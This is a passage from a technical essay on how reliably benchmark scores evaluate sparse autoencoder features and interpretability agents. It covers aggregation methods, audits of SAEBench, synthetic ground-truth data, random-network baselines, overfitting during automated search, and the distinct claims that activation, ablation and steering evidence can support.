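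The order can also shift when a researcher tests a new method alongside weaker versions of it. Where the new method beats an existing rival, the weaker versions often beat the rival too and push it several places down, but where the rival wins, it finishes only one place ahead of the new method. Adding the weaker versions therefore increases the new method's lead in mean rank without any change in its performance. In *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) describe this problem and recommend tests that use only the results of the two methods being compared.

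This effect could affect InterpAgent's candidates, because one baseline explanation competes with up to four revisions from the same process. Even without it, a revision would come first 80% of the time if all five explanations were equally good. Revisions actually came first 83% of the time with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando take these results as a consistent improvement over the baseline, but the Gemini figure is about what chance would produce, and GPT-4o mini's baselines won more often than chance would predict. Having five explanations to choose from may still help, but the win rates don't show that a typical revision is better than the original.

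No way of combining orders avoids every problem of this kind. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) restates Arrow's theorem, which is about voters but applies equally if each metric is treated as a voter. The theorem covers rules that put A above B whenever every metric does, and that order A and B based only on how the metrics order those two. With three or more candidates, the only such rules always copy the order given by one particular metric.

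The theorem assumes that the metrics can disagree in any way, which may not be true of real metrics. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) tests whether language models can be arranged in a line so that each metric ranks models lower the further they are, in either direction, from a single peak. When this condition holds, majority votes between pairs of models can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The condition held on all 57 subjects of a knowledge test for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics that the study examined.

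The theorem doesn't apply to the benchmark's plain mean, because the mean uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. A new submission can't reverse the order of two existing ones, because each score depends only on the feature itself and the reference. However, the mean lets a gain on one measure offset a loss on another at an arbitrary rate.

### Other means, minimum scores and Pareto comparison

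A geometric or harmonic mean gives less credit for being excellent on one score and poor on another. AxBench uses a harmonic mean for its three steering ratings. For four of the Portuguese features, the choice of mean matters a great deal:

| Feature | Rank | Activation | Steering | Plain mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41424 (reference) | 100 | 100 | 85.0 | 95.0 | 94.7 | 94.4 |
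| 27283 | 30.8 | 91.7 | 84.4 | 68.9 | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| 49607 | 4.0 | 100 | 88.8 | 64.2 | 32.8 | 11.0 |
| 114418 | 0.08 | 41.7 | 0 | 13.9 | 0 | 0 |

Geometric and harmonic means both remove the undeserved credit for features that don't steer, including the imaginary one that scored 95.2. But they also give the Rank score even more influence. A single silent text can bring Rank close to zero, and either mean would then pull down the overall score, however well the feature does otherwise. Unlike a zero rating for an answer in AxBench, a Rank score near zero doesn't always indicate a basic failure.

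*The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification* (2026) calls an arbitrarily chosen mean "a recipe for trouble". It judges a combination of two scores partly by how closely the combined order agrees with each original order, using Kendall's correlation. For the ten agents, the overall score's correlation is 0.82 with Rank, 0.82 with Activation and 0.51 with Steering, so the plain mean is a lopsided compromise between the three.

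Minimum scores deal with compensation more directly. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves by example that any weighted average can rank one system above another that is better on the dimension that matters most. With three equal weights, a system that scores 100, 100 and 0 averages 66.7 and ranks above one that scores 60 on everything, even if the third dimension matters most. The paper proposes checking first that each system meets the essential requirements, then using the average only to rank those that do.

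For the Portuguese features, minimums of 90 on Activation and 50 on Steering would keep 41424, 27283 and 49607 and reject the three that failed to steer. But it is hard to decide where to set the minimums. Raising the Activation minimum to 95 would also reject 27283, and a Rank minimum of 10 would reject 49607. The human-chosen reference for real estate listings scores 39.4 on Steering, so a minimum of 50 would reject it too. Minimums make most sense when someone has a use in mind. For example, a person who wants to steer a model could require that no more than 40% of the outputs are broken, which would rule out Kimi K3's real-estate feature and keep the one that GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 chose.

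A Pareto comparison needs no weights or minimums. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) defines one method as dominating another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of methods that no other method dominates. Among the ten agents, the front consists of Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, and Kimi K3 dominates the other seven. Among the Portuguese features, the front consists of the reference and 49607. Feature 27283 is not on the front because the reference beats it on all three scores, even though it ranks above 49607 by plain mean.

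The comparison does not rank the members of the front, and small differences can determine which candidates are on it. Kimi K3 dominates GPT-5.6 Sol only because it leads by 0.10 points on Steering, where both agents vary by two or three points between runs. The more scores there are, the less often one candidate beats another on all of them, so with seven metrics the front may contain much of the list. InterpAgent uses Pareto dominance as a filter alongside its mean ranks. In the coding and medical example, this filter would reject the fourth refined explanation but not the first, so the coding explanation's narrow lead would still depend on a third candidate.

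*Knowledge Manifold Optimization for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a project that first ranked promising research areas by a weighted sum of six quantities, such as novelty and reliability, and then replaced the sum with a Pareto search. The developers had found no basis for deciding how much of one quantity was worth a given loss of another, and concluded that their weights reflected value judgments rather than anything learned from data. The same is true of the benchmark's three equal weights. The developers still thought the weighted sum was useful for screening.

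### When one number is still useful

The best argument for the overall score is its use in screening, which here means sorting ten agents roughly into better and worse. Beauducel and Kock give the usual arguments for and against composites, that they condense a complicated situation for decision-makers but mislead them when badly built or misread. For screening, the benchmark's composite holds up fairly well. Kimi K3 comes first and GPT-5.6 Luna last whether one uses the plain mean, leaves out Rank, standardises the scores or takes a geometric mean of the agents' averages. Most agents in between move by only a place or two.

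Tan and colleagues call the overall score a default summary for the leaderboard and advise readers to evaluate the three components separately. That advice matters most for an agent such as GPT-5.6 Sol, whose total of 57.28 makes it look like one of the weaker agents. Its component scores show that it finds selective features and steers about as well as the leader, but that its features often activate weakly or not at all on some of the texts. A first step to improve it could be to have it check each candidate's rank on more varied texts, which the probe interface already allows.

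## The reliability of the scores: reference features, test texts, judges and noise

Before any agent began to search, Tan and colleagues picked the benchmark's reference features, assembled the test texts, set the steering scales and chose the judge. Different choices could have given the same features different scores.

### Test texts that helped choose the references

Tan and colleagues used the feature from Neuronpedia's public steering preset as the reference when a concept had one, as "cat" does. For the other concepts, they retrieved candidates with six positive and six negative texts, then checked them on eight positive, eight hard-negative and four neutral texts. The evaluator scores submissions on those same 20 texts, which the agents never saw, so the references had an advantage.

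Chance can noticeably affect scores on a test set this small. Suppose a feature would have an AUROC of 0.9 over an unlimited supply of similar texts. By a standard approximation, its AUROC measured on 8 positive and 12 control texts would typically be off by about 0.08, or 16 points of Activation score. If someone tests five such features and keeps the best, its measured AUROC will often be close to 1. The references' average Activation score of 98.92 therefore probably overstates their performance on new texts, and their six-point lead over Kimi K3 may be partly due to selection.

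The Portuguese reference, 41424, has an AUROC of 1.000 on the evaluator's texts but did worse on texts that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote during its search:

| Text | 41424 (reference) | 49607 (Sol's choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese passage about Sunday mornings | 20.96 | 7.04 |
| Portuguese request for a restaurant table | 26.81 | 6.62 |
| English paragraph about the Portuguese language | 33.67 | 0.00 |
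| Spanish translation of the Sunday passage | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Galician translation of the Sunday passage | 8.62 | 4.19 |
| List of Portuguese words | 23.08 | 5.04 |

With the first two texts as positives and the other four as controls, the reference feature orders five of the eight pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.625 and an Activation score of 25. Sol's feature, 49607, scores 100, but Sol used these texts to choose it, so this comparison is biased in the other direction, toward 49607. Its score of 100 on the evaluator's texts is better evidence, because Sol did not use those texts to choose it.

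The reference gave an even larger false alarm on Claude Opus 4.8's French passage about Brazil, where it reached 45.58. In the same probe, a Portuguese passage about a neighbour's new car activated the reference at only 10.02, below its highest activation on the evaluator's controls.

Both of the texts that activated the reference feature so strongly mention Brazil. When Kimi K3 tested an English passage about Portugal that didn't mention Brazil, the feature stayed at zero. Three texts are too few to show that the feature responds to Brazil, and the evaluator's test couldn't have shown whether it does, because none of its 20 texts mentions the country. One control text that mentioned Brazil could have lowered the reference feature's score to 83.3.

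Tan and colleagues argue that the references are a fixed point of comparison, not an artificially tuned competitor, because people identified these features in advance through public presets and a documented procedure. This defence is reasonable for comparing agents with one another, because all ten face the same references and texts. It is weaker for comparing agents with the references. An agent that submits the reference, as Claude Opus 5 often did, also benefits from how Tan and colleagues selected it.

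### Other features that could have been the reference

A fixed reference is also not necessarily the best feature in the dictionary. For real estate listings, none of nine runs by three agents ended with the reference, and seven ended with feature 17219, which steers more than twice as strongly as the reference.

The choice of reference affects Rank most directly. Claude Opus 4.8's Portuguese feature, 27283, has a mean rank of about 71, inferred from its Rank score. If that feature had been the reference, GPT-5.6 Sol's feature would have scored 20 on Rank instead of 4, and the current reference would have scored 169. Tan and colleagues suggest that future versions could use several references per concept.

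A dictionary from another training run might not contain the same reference feature. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The figure may differ for Gemma Scope, but a new run could also divide the concept among its features differently.

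Human answers can also be wrong. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared an agent's explanations of model components with those in six published analyses. One analysis described a component of a small model as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so the team checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the component attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. Scoring the agent by its agreement with the published analysis would have counted its failure to confirm the description as an error.

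### Tuned scales and a single judge

The evaluator searches for a good steering scale for submissions but uses frozen scales for references. This favours the submissions, since a different scale might have suited the reference better. The advantage may be small, because the frozen scales come from a Neuronpedia preset or from earlier calibration. For Portuguese, the two submissions that steer ended up at the same scale as the reference. For real estate, some of the reference's large deficit could come from its scale, and running the same search for the reference would show whether it does.

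GPT-4o gave all 14,880 ratings in the benchmark's steering tests. It reads only Gemma's answers, so it can't favour agents from its own developer. Its two passes reduce the effect of answer order, but any other bias affects both passes. For example, it appears to mark down the target relevance of poor answers, which may be one such bias.

The ratings for following the instruction are stranger. When Gemma was steered with feature 84579 and asked for a four-line poem about moonlight, it wrote four rhyming lines in English. GPT-4o rated this 0 out of 4 in both passes. With feature 27283, Gemma wrote eleven repetitive lines in Portuguese and got full marks. GPT-4o seems to have treated the missing Portuguese as a failure to do the task, although Portuguese was not part of the instruction.

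These ratings don't enter the Steering score, but they affect what one can conclude about the side effects of steering. In the 13 tasks where every agent submitted an alternative to the reference at least once, those alternatives averaged about 1 out of 4 for following instructions. That low average may partly reflect how the judge rates answers, rather than damage to Gemma's answers. Rating the target and the instruction in separate prompts, as AxBench does, might reduce the problem. Tan and colleagues propose using several judges and human checks.

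### What the error margins leave out

The ± values on the leaderboard mainly measure how much an agent's choices vary between runs. GLM-5.2 submitted the same feature in all three runs on 20% of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most consistent agent, did so on 55%.

All three runs use the same test texts, instructions and judge, so the margins leave out the uncertainty from those choices. By the approximation above, a new set of texts would typically shift the score of a feature with a true AUROC of 0.9 by 16 points on a single task. Averaged over 20 independent tasks, the shift would be three to four points. Comparisons between agents are somewhat more reliable, because an unusually hard text tends to lower several agents' scores together. Still, a lead of two or three points on Activation could disappear with new texts even if every agent resubmitted the same features.

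### An audit of SAEBench

Researchers who design new kinds of sparse autoencoder face a similar problem when they compare whole dictionaries. Many use *SAEBench*, a suite of tests that Can, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) announced as a comprehensive benchmark. Chanin (2026), one of its developers, later audited six of its metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, testing whether they give stable results, distinguish between dictionaries and agree with known answers.

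The two metrics that did worst both remove features and measure the effect on classifiers that read the model's internal state:

- **Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP)** starts with one classifier for each class in a category, such as each profession. The researchers remove the $N$ features whose removal most damages one classifier and measure how much more that classifier suffers than the others.
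- **Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR)** starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one that learned from data in which all the doctors are men. The researchers remove the $N$ features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears.

A good dictionary should do well on both, because its features should make it possible to remove one concept without harming others.

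To test stability, Chanin ran each metric five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the random seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the scores of two dictionaries, each run once, must differ by about $3.93\,s$ for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
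| Classification from 5 features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 features removed, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. If single runs on two dictionaries gave 0.06 and 0.12, there would be no good reason to prefer the second dictionary.

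Chanin then scored dictionaries at many points during their training. A quality metric should generally rise as a dictionary trains, but TPP and SCR both fell during training when calculated by removing 500 features. With the usual 10 features removed, SCR still fell for two of four dictionaries.

Even the better metrics were unreliable for comparing similar dictionaries. Chanin trained four variants of one design, each from three random seeds, and calculated 34 metrics. Only seven were clearly better than chance at telling the variants apart, and four of those measure reconstruction. On several of the others, including some settings of SCR and TPP, a different variant scored best for each seed. The average rank correlation between metrics was also lower for similar dictionaries, at 0.08, than for dictionaries with very different designs, at 0.44.

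*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found that a short extra round of training improved some dictionaries on classification but lowered their SCR scores, and suggested a trade-off between goals of interpretability. But if SCR can fall as a dictionary improves, as the results above suggest, the lower scores don't necessarily mean that the dictionaries got worse at anything.

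### Synthetic data with known answers

A metric can be stable and still measure the wrong thing. Checking whether it measures the right thing requires knowing the true features, which nobody knows for a real language model. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) therefore generate artificial internal states from features they define themselves.

The standard version has 16,384 features, each with a random direction of length 1. To make a state, the generator decides which features are active, gives each a random strength and adds up their directions:

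$$x = b + \sum_i c_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength, and $b$ is a constant. The strength is zero for most features. About two thirds of the features belong to trees in which a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is, much as a text about algebra is also about mathematics. Most features are rare, though some are common. The autoencoder receives only the sums and has to recover the directions from them.

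Researchers can then score the autoencoder against the true features in two ways. They can match its decoder directions to the true directions and average the cosine similarities. They can also compute an F1 score for whether its features are active at the right times.

Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five designs on this data, each with 4,096 features, and built artificial versions of three SAEBench metrics. These are the rank correlations between each metric and the average cosine with the true directions:

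| Metric | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification from 1, 4 or 16 features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP, 10, 100 or 500 removed | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP on features too rare for the dictionary to cover | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, 10, 100 or 500 removed | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

At its usual setting, TPP had no relation to how well a dictionary had recovered the true directions. It correlated better on features that the dictionaries weren't expected to contain, which should have been a negative control. SCR did well at its usual setting, but at higher settings it gave better dictionaries lower scores. Even with ten features removed, a perfect dictionary made from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

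One possible cause is that both metrics remove a fixed number of features. In a perfect dictionary, removing one feature is enough to erase a concept that corresponds to one true feature, so the other 9 or 499 removals affect unrelated concepts. A worse dictionary may spread the concept over many features, so removing many of them affects unrelated concepts less.

Classification came out best, but its accuracy can reach a ceiling. With 16 features, nearly every autoencoder exceeded 99% accuracy on single concepts, even though their average cosine similarities with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The benchmark's Activation score has a similar ceiling.

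Synthetic data assumes that a model's internal state is a sum of feature directions, which may not be true of real models. An autoencoder that fails on *SynthSAEBench* is therefore very unlikely to work on a real model, but one that succeeds may still fail there. The same caution applies to metrics. At its usual setting, SCR's correlation with the ground truth ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variations of the synthetic data, partly because of sampling noise. Chanin couldn't test automated interpretability this way because artificial features have no text to explain.

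Even when the true features are known, the ranking of designs can differ between studies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a design called Matryoshka did best, with an average cosine of 0.78. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the same benchmark with different settings and a related measure. In that study, Matryoshka did worst, at 0.31 to 0.38, and a simpler design called TopK reached 0.64 to 0.83.

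### Interpretable features in random networks

Another way to check a score is to apply it where there should be little to find. Heap et al. trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. If a score measures what a model has learned, it should be much lower for these models than for trained ones.

They used the Pythia family, with models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

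- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but keeping the trained vectors that represent each token on the way in and out
- a control in which every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector, so the same word never looks the same twice.

For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features, had Llama 3.1 70B write explanations and scored these mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the AUROC curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near the chance level of 0.5. Detection gave similar results. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in smaller models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

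A random network can have features that are easy to explain because it still receives meaningful text. Suppose the input is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ says which few concepts are present, the columns of $D$ are their directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by random weights $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

In a randomised model, the directions have changed, but the same few concepts are still present, and an autoencoder may find them. For example, the word "small" always enters the network as the same vector, and one feature had activations of about 45 on "small" in three unrelated texts. Its explanation is easy to write and predicts its activations well.

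Heap et al. used the entropy of a feature's activations, $-\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$, to measure how specific the feature is to single tokens, where $p_t$ is the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, and some features were both spread over many tokens and easy to explain. In the randomised models, entropy was usually lower and didn't rise in the same way. The trained models had therefore learned more abstract features, but this difference didn't show up in the average interpretability score.

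Heap et al. don't conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models, and some replies make much the same point, defending the autoencoders more than the score. In the LessWrong discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter attributed the similar scores to features for single tokens, which are the easiest to explain, and gave position in a text as an example of a feature that a random network wouldn't produce. Another blamed the evaluation methods and expected features from random networks to look much worse on inspection.

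The result also matters for selectivity, because a feature for the word "cat" could get a high Activation score if all the positive texts contain that word, even in a network that has learned nothing about cats. The Portuguese test is harder to pass this way, because no word occurs in all eight Portuguese sentences and averaging the three highest activations reduces the effect of a single word. Repeating the benchmark's searches on a randomised Gemma would show how much of each Activation score depends on training. A high Steering score would be much harder to get on that model, because it wouldn't write coherent text even without steering.

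Causal tests need their own baselines. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* kept the language model intact and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, either the feature directions or the pattern of activations. These partly random autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and classification (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). A successful edit may therefore be weak evidence that training found the right directions, at least when the score covers a whole dictionary.

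### When a score becomes a target

Flaws in a score matter more once someone optimises for it. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, for example, Chanin had Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly propose a change to an autoencoder, train it on SynthSAEBench and write up the result. Claude raised the F1 score from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight, and to 0.97 within another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin. The average cosine similarity with the true directions rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

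These gains were real on the synthetic data, because both measures use the true features, but it was less clear whether they transferred to language models. One of the main changes was an encoder that refines its activations over several steps, which Claude adapted from a 2010 paper. It seemed to break on real models with the setting that worked on synthetic data, and with weaker settings Chanin couldn't distinguish any improvement from noise. Chanin suspects that Claude had partly fitted its design to the one synthetic model it was using. Properly testing a single change on SAEBench could cost more than $1,000, and the metrics often gave conflicting results.

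In the same project, with more than three refinement steps, the autoencoder reconstructed the states better but tracked the true features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had already seen this in Matching Pursuit, a design that improved reconstruction by exploiting noise from overlapping features. A designer who optimised reconstruction without knowing the true features would have mistaken both results for progress.

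Automated search also makes it easier to mistake luck for improvement, because an agent can try far more ideas than a person. One reader of Chanin's post said that early gains in a similar project had come from "climbing randomness" and recommended reporting results on data that the search never used. Chanin agreed that some of Claude's gains were probably noise. SAEScientist-Bench keeps its test texts away from the agents, which prevents them from fitting their methods to those texts during a search.

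A score can remain useful even after it has been optimised. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), agents developed models for data analysis and tried to make them easier for other agents to interpret. Interpretability scores on held-out tests still correlated strongly with how useful the models were in later tasks, but the paper recommends making the tests more robust as agents become more sophisticated.

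Scores can also be unreliable because the models involved may already know the published answers. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1, which powered their agent, could list from memory the components of one well-known circuit (a group of components that together perform a task) and their roles. It never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis, and its explanations still contained mistakes, so the results alone wouldn't have revealed that it knew the circuit. GPT-5, which judged the explanations, also recalled the circuit.

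To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy changed little at first but fell sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so memory alone couldn't explain the agent's success. Tan and colleagues have published the numbers of all 20 reference features, so later models may learn them in training. Scrambling the probe's replies would be a simple way to check for this, because an agent that still picked the reference out of 131,072 features would almost certainly be remembering it.

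## What each score can support in an interpretability claim

Even a reliable score supports only some of the claims that researchers want to make about a feature. Many of those claims rest on an argument like this:

1. The feature separates texts with the concept from texts without it.
2. So the feature represents the concept.
3. So the model uses the feature.
4. So changing the feature controls the model's behaviour.

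The Activation score measures only the first of these, and only for the texts in the test. To conclude that the feature represents the concept, researchers also have to rule out everything else that differed between the two sets of texts. They need controls that share other properties of the positive texts, as "copycat" shares the letters c-a-t with texts about cats, and positive texts that express the concept in unusual ways. A feature that fails to activate on a third of the positive texts represents at most part of the concept.

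A feature can represent a concept without the model using it. Rank gives a hint about use, because a feature that contributes more to the internal state is more likely to matter. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B each time the model ran, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. But even a strong signal may have no effect on later layers. A direct test is to remove the feature, or give it the value it has on another natural input, and see whether the behaviour changes. If the behaviour stays the same even when you also remove related features, the model probably doesn't use the feature for it.

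A correlation between a feature and a behaviour doesn't show that the feature causes the behaviour. In their study of paper and realised losses, Walsh and Barkett found that Gemma made larger wagers on prompts further along the "realised" direction, by about 84 Swiss francs per standard deviation. But the prompts influenced both the position along the direction and the wager. After they controlled for the kind of prompt, the difference fell to 5 francs, indistinguishable from zero. Within matched pairs of prompts, the correlation was only 0.07.

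The Steering score tests control directly. The claim of control fails if no scale changes the behaviour without making the text incoherent, or if random directions work equally well. The score doesn't support or refute the earlier steps. Steering may succeed only at a scale far above the feature's normal activation, as it does for feature 49607, and it may fail because the model uses the feature alongside others that carry the same information.

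### A feature 56 times more active on failures

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) used this kind of argument to get from a striking contrast to a causal explanation, then tested the explanation. They gave GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) 300 prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The model got 239 right and 61 wrong.

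They then compared the activations of 24,576 features at layer 8 between the two groups. Feature 17491 averaged 10.28 on the failures and 0.18 on the successes, a ratio of about 56, with a Cohen's d of 2.93. Neuronpedia's automatic label for it was about cryptographic keys. One of the eight objects in the prompts was "the keys", so the researchers first thought that this phrase activated a feature for cryptographic keys, which disrupted the model's search for the right name.

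The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys", compared with 19 of the other 255. The feature was active on 42 failures and three successes, the same split as for the "keys" prompts. Its average activation on the prompts that activated it was about 14.9 for failures and 14.5 for successes, so the ratio of 56 mostly reflects how often the phrase occurs in each group.

The AUROC has the same explanation. The feature alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.839. A detector that outputs 1 for "the keys" and 0 for any other object would get 0.838.

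Moghadasi and Ghaderi then removed the feature's contribution at every token of the 45 "keys" prompts. Accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. If the feature had caused the failures, accuracy should have risen towards the 92.5% on the other prompts. The failures therefore didn't depend on this feature alone at this layer.

The researchers offer three possible explanations: the feature is a by-product of reading "keys", several features share the effect, or the damage happens before layer 8. The second has some support, because nine other features had a Cohen's d of at least 2.66. Their average activations on the failures add up to 7.3, compared with 10.3 for feature 17491, so ablating that feature alone left much of the combined activation in place. Ablating all ten together would be a better test.

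Removing a feature tests whether it is necessary for the failures, so the result doesn't support Moghadasi and Ghaderi's additional claim that the feature isn't a sufficient cause. To test sufficiency, one would add the feature to prompts about a drink or a book and see whether the model starts to fail.

The failures may also have a more ordinary explanation. "The keys to the" is a common phrase, and the scoring counts any first word other than the correct name as a failure, so GPT-2 could fail by starting to write "the keys to the house". The published predictions would show how often this happened.

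Across five random sets of prompts, the failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%, but feature 17491 had the largest effect size in only one set. A classifier that used the whole internal state predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.929, about the same as one that used the 100 features with the largest effect sizes (0.927). The contrast had led the researchers to a real weakness in the model, but not to the mechanism behind it.

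### Five claims and the evidence for each

The phrase "a feature for this concept" can cover five claims, and separating them makes the GPT-2 result easier to interpret. The last column applies each claim to feature 49607 and Portuguese.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence against it | Feature 49607 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept can be read from the model | A classifier on the internal state works on new texts with close controls | Several kinds of classifier do no better than chance | Supported, since the feature itself reads it |
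| This feature detects the concept | High AUROC against close controls, and few silent texts | Controls that outrank the positives, or positives that leave it silent | Supported on 20 test texts |
| This feature is the concept's main representation | Better strength and coverage than rival features, with similar selectivity | A rival that is as selective and much stronger | Doubtful, because feature 41424 is 3.5 times as active |
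| This feature can induce the concept | Steering beats the controls and leaves the text usable | No effect at any scale that leaves the text usable | Supported at a scale of 160 |
| The model relies on this feature | Removing it, or swapping its natural values, changes the behaviour | No change even after removing related features too | Untested |

In the GPT-2 case, the internal state contained information about coming failures, and feature 17491 detected part of it. The feature scored 0.839 and the whole state scored 0.929, so other parts of the state held information the feature lacked. This counts against calling the feature the main representation of failure, even though it had the largest effect size. Calling a feature the main representation means comparing it with the others, so the claim can fail when someone finds a better one. There may also be no main representation, if the model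 spreads the concept over many features and none stands out.

The claim that a model relies on a feature is the hardest to refute, because parallel neurons can compensate when researchers silence one neuron. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) describes this as self-repair in the networks that make a model refuse harmful requests. A single ablation with no effect therefore shows that the model can work without the feature, but the model may still use the feature when it is intact.

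If ablating a feature makes the output worse in every respect, the feature may be important for reasons unrelated to the concept. An ablation test of a Portuguese feature therefore needs a comparison task, such as answering English questions that also activate the feature, and a comparison with ablating other features of similar strength.

### Scoring what a feature reads and what it writes

Describing a feature's input and output separately can keep these claims distinct. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent called DAFI that writes three descriptions of a feature: what activates it, what it promotes when amplified, and how the two are related. Each description has its own score.

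For the Input score, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature if the description is right, and closely related prompts that should not. If $A$ is the share of the first kind that activate it and $B$ the share of the second kind that don't, then

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2AB}{A + B}$$

A description that is too broad lowers $B$, and one that names the wrong trigger lowers $A$. To pass, both have to reach 0.8.

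For the Output score, DAFI amplifies the feature and records which next tokens become more likely and which become less likely. The score is the share of the total increase that falls on tokens matching the description, minus a penalty for matching tokens that became less likely. Suppose the token scores of "cute", "lovely" and "table" rise by 3, 2 and 1, and that of "fierce" falls by 1. The description "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase, so its Output score is 0.83. A broader description that also covers "fierce" gets (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Both exceed the pass mark of 0.5.

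If all four changes were a hundred times smaller, both descriptions would keep their scores. The Output score therefore measures how well a description fits the feature's effect, not how large the effect is, so a feature with a high Output score could still be useless for steering.

For the Functional score, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports the proposed relation between the two ends, and 4 is a pass. Two human experts rated 40 features, and their ratings agreed well with the language model's (rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78). But the experts and the language model were both judging whether the proposed relation makes sense, and a sensible relation isn't evidence that the model being studied relies on the feature.

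Liu and colleagues tested DAFI on 250 Gemma Scope features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B. Its first descriptions passed all three tests for 20 features. After up to ten rounds of revision, its descriptions passed for 200. The second count is probably a little high, because DAFI used these same scores to revise its descriptions and kept the best round. On a set of 100 features, its Input score averaged 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, an earlier agent that describes only the input side. Its Output score averaged 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for an earlier method that describes only the output side.

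For 215 features, both the input and the output description passed, so the two could be compared:

| Relation between the ends | Share of features | Activated by | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Different but related concepts | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No established relation | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

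A label based only on activations would thus miss something about the output of most features. Fewer than 70.7% of features may fail a steering test, though, because a judge looking for tourism would probably give credit for a paragraph about Malibu. The first two rows are also hard to tell apart, and the two experts chose the same relation for only 70% of the features they rated. One feature that responds to game mechanics and promotes "balance" and "nerf" counts as two related concepts, though another reader might call it one.

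DAFI also showed that testing tokens one at a time can miss what activates a feature. One feature at layer 18 stayed at zero when DAFI tested nearly all of the model's 256,000 tokens individually. When the word "Despite" came first, 39 tokens activated it, most strongly "soundness" and "flawless". Someone who tested only single tokens would have concluded that the feature was dead, so anyone reporting coverage has to specify what kinds of text were tested.

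Knowing both a feature's input and output behavior helped somewhat with choosing features to steer. On 500 AxBench concepts, Liu and colleagues had a language model predict from DAFI's descriptions and scores which features would steer well. Averaged over different cut-offs, the selected features steered 23.2% better than an unfiltered set and 30.5% better than features selected by the output score of Arad and colleagues. These figures imply that filtering by output score did about 6% worse than not filtering. That filter had helped on Gemma-2-9B, so whether it works seems to depend on the model or the test procedure. The unfiltered average here was only 0.140 out of 2, so the typical feature would still steer weakly after a 23.2% gain.

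### Neurons as detectors and as steering vectors

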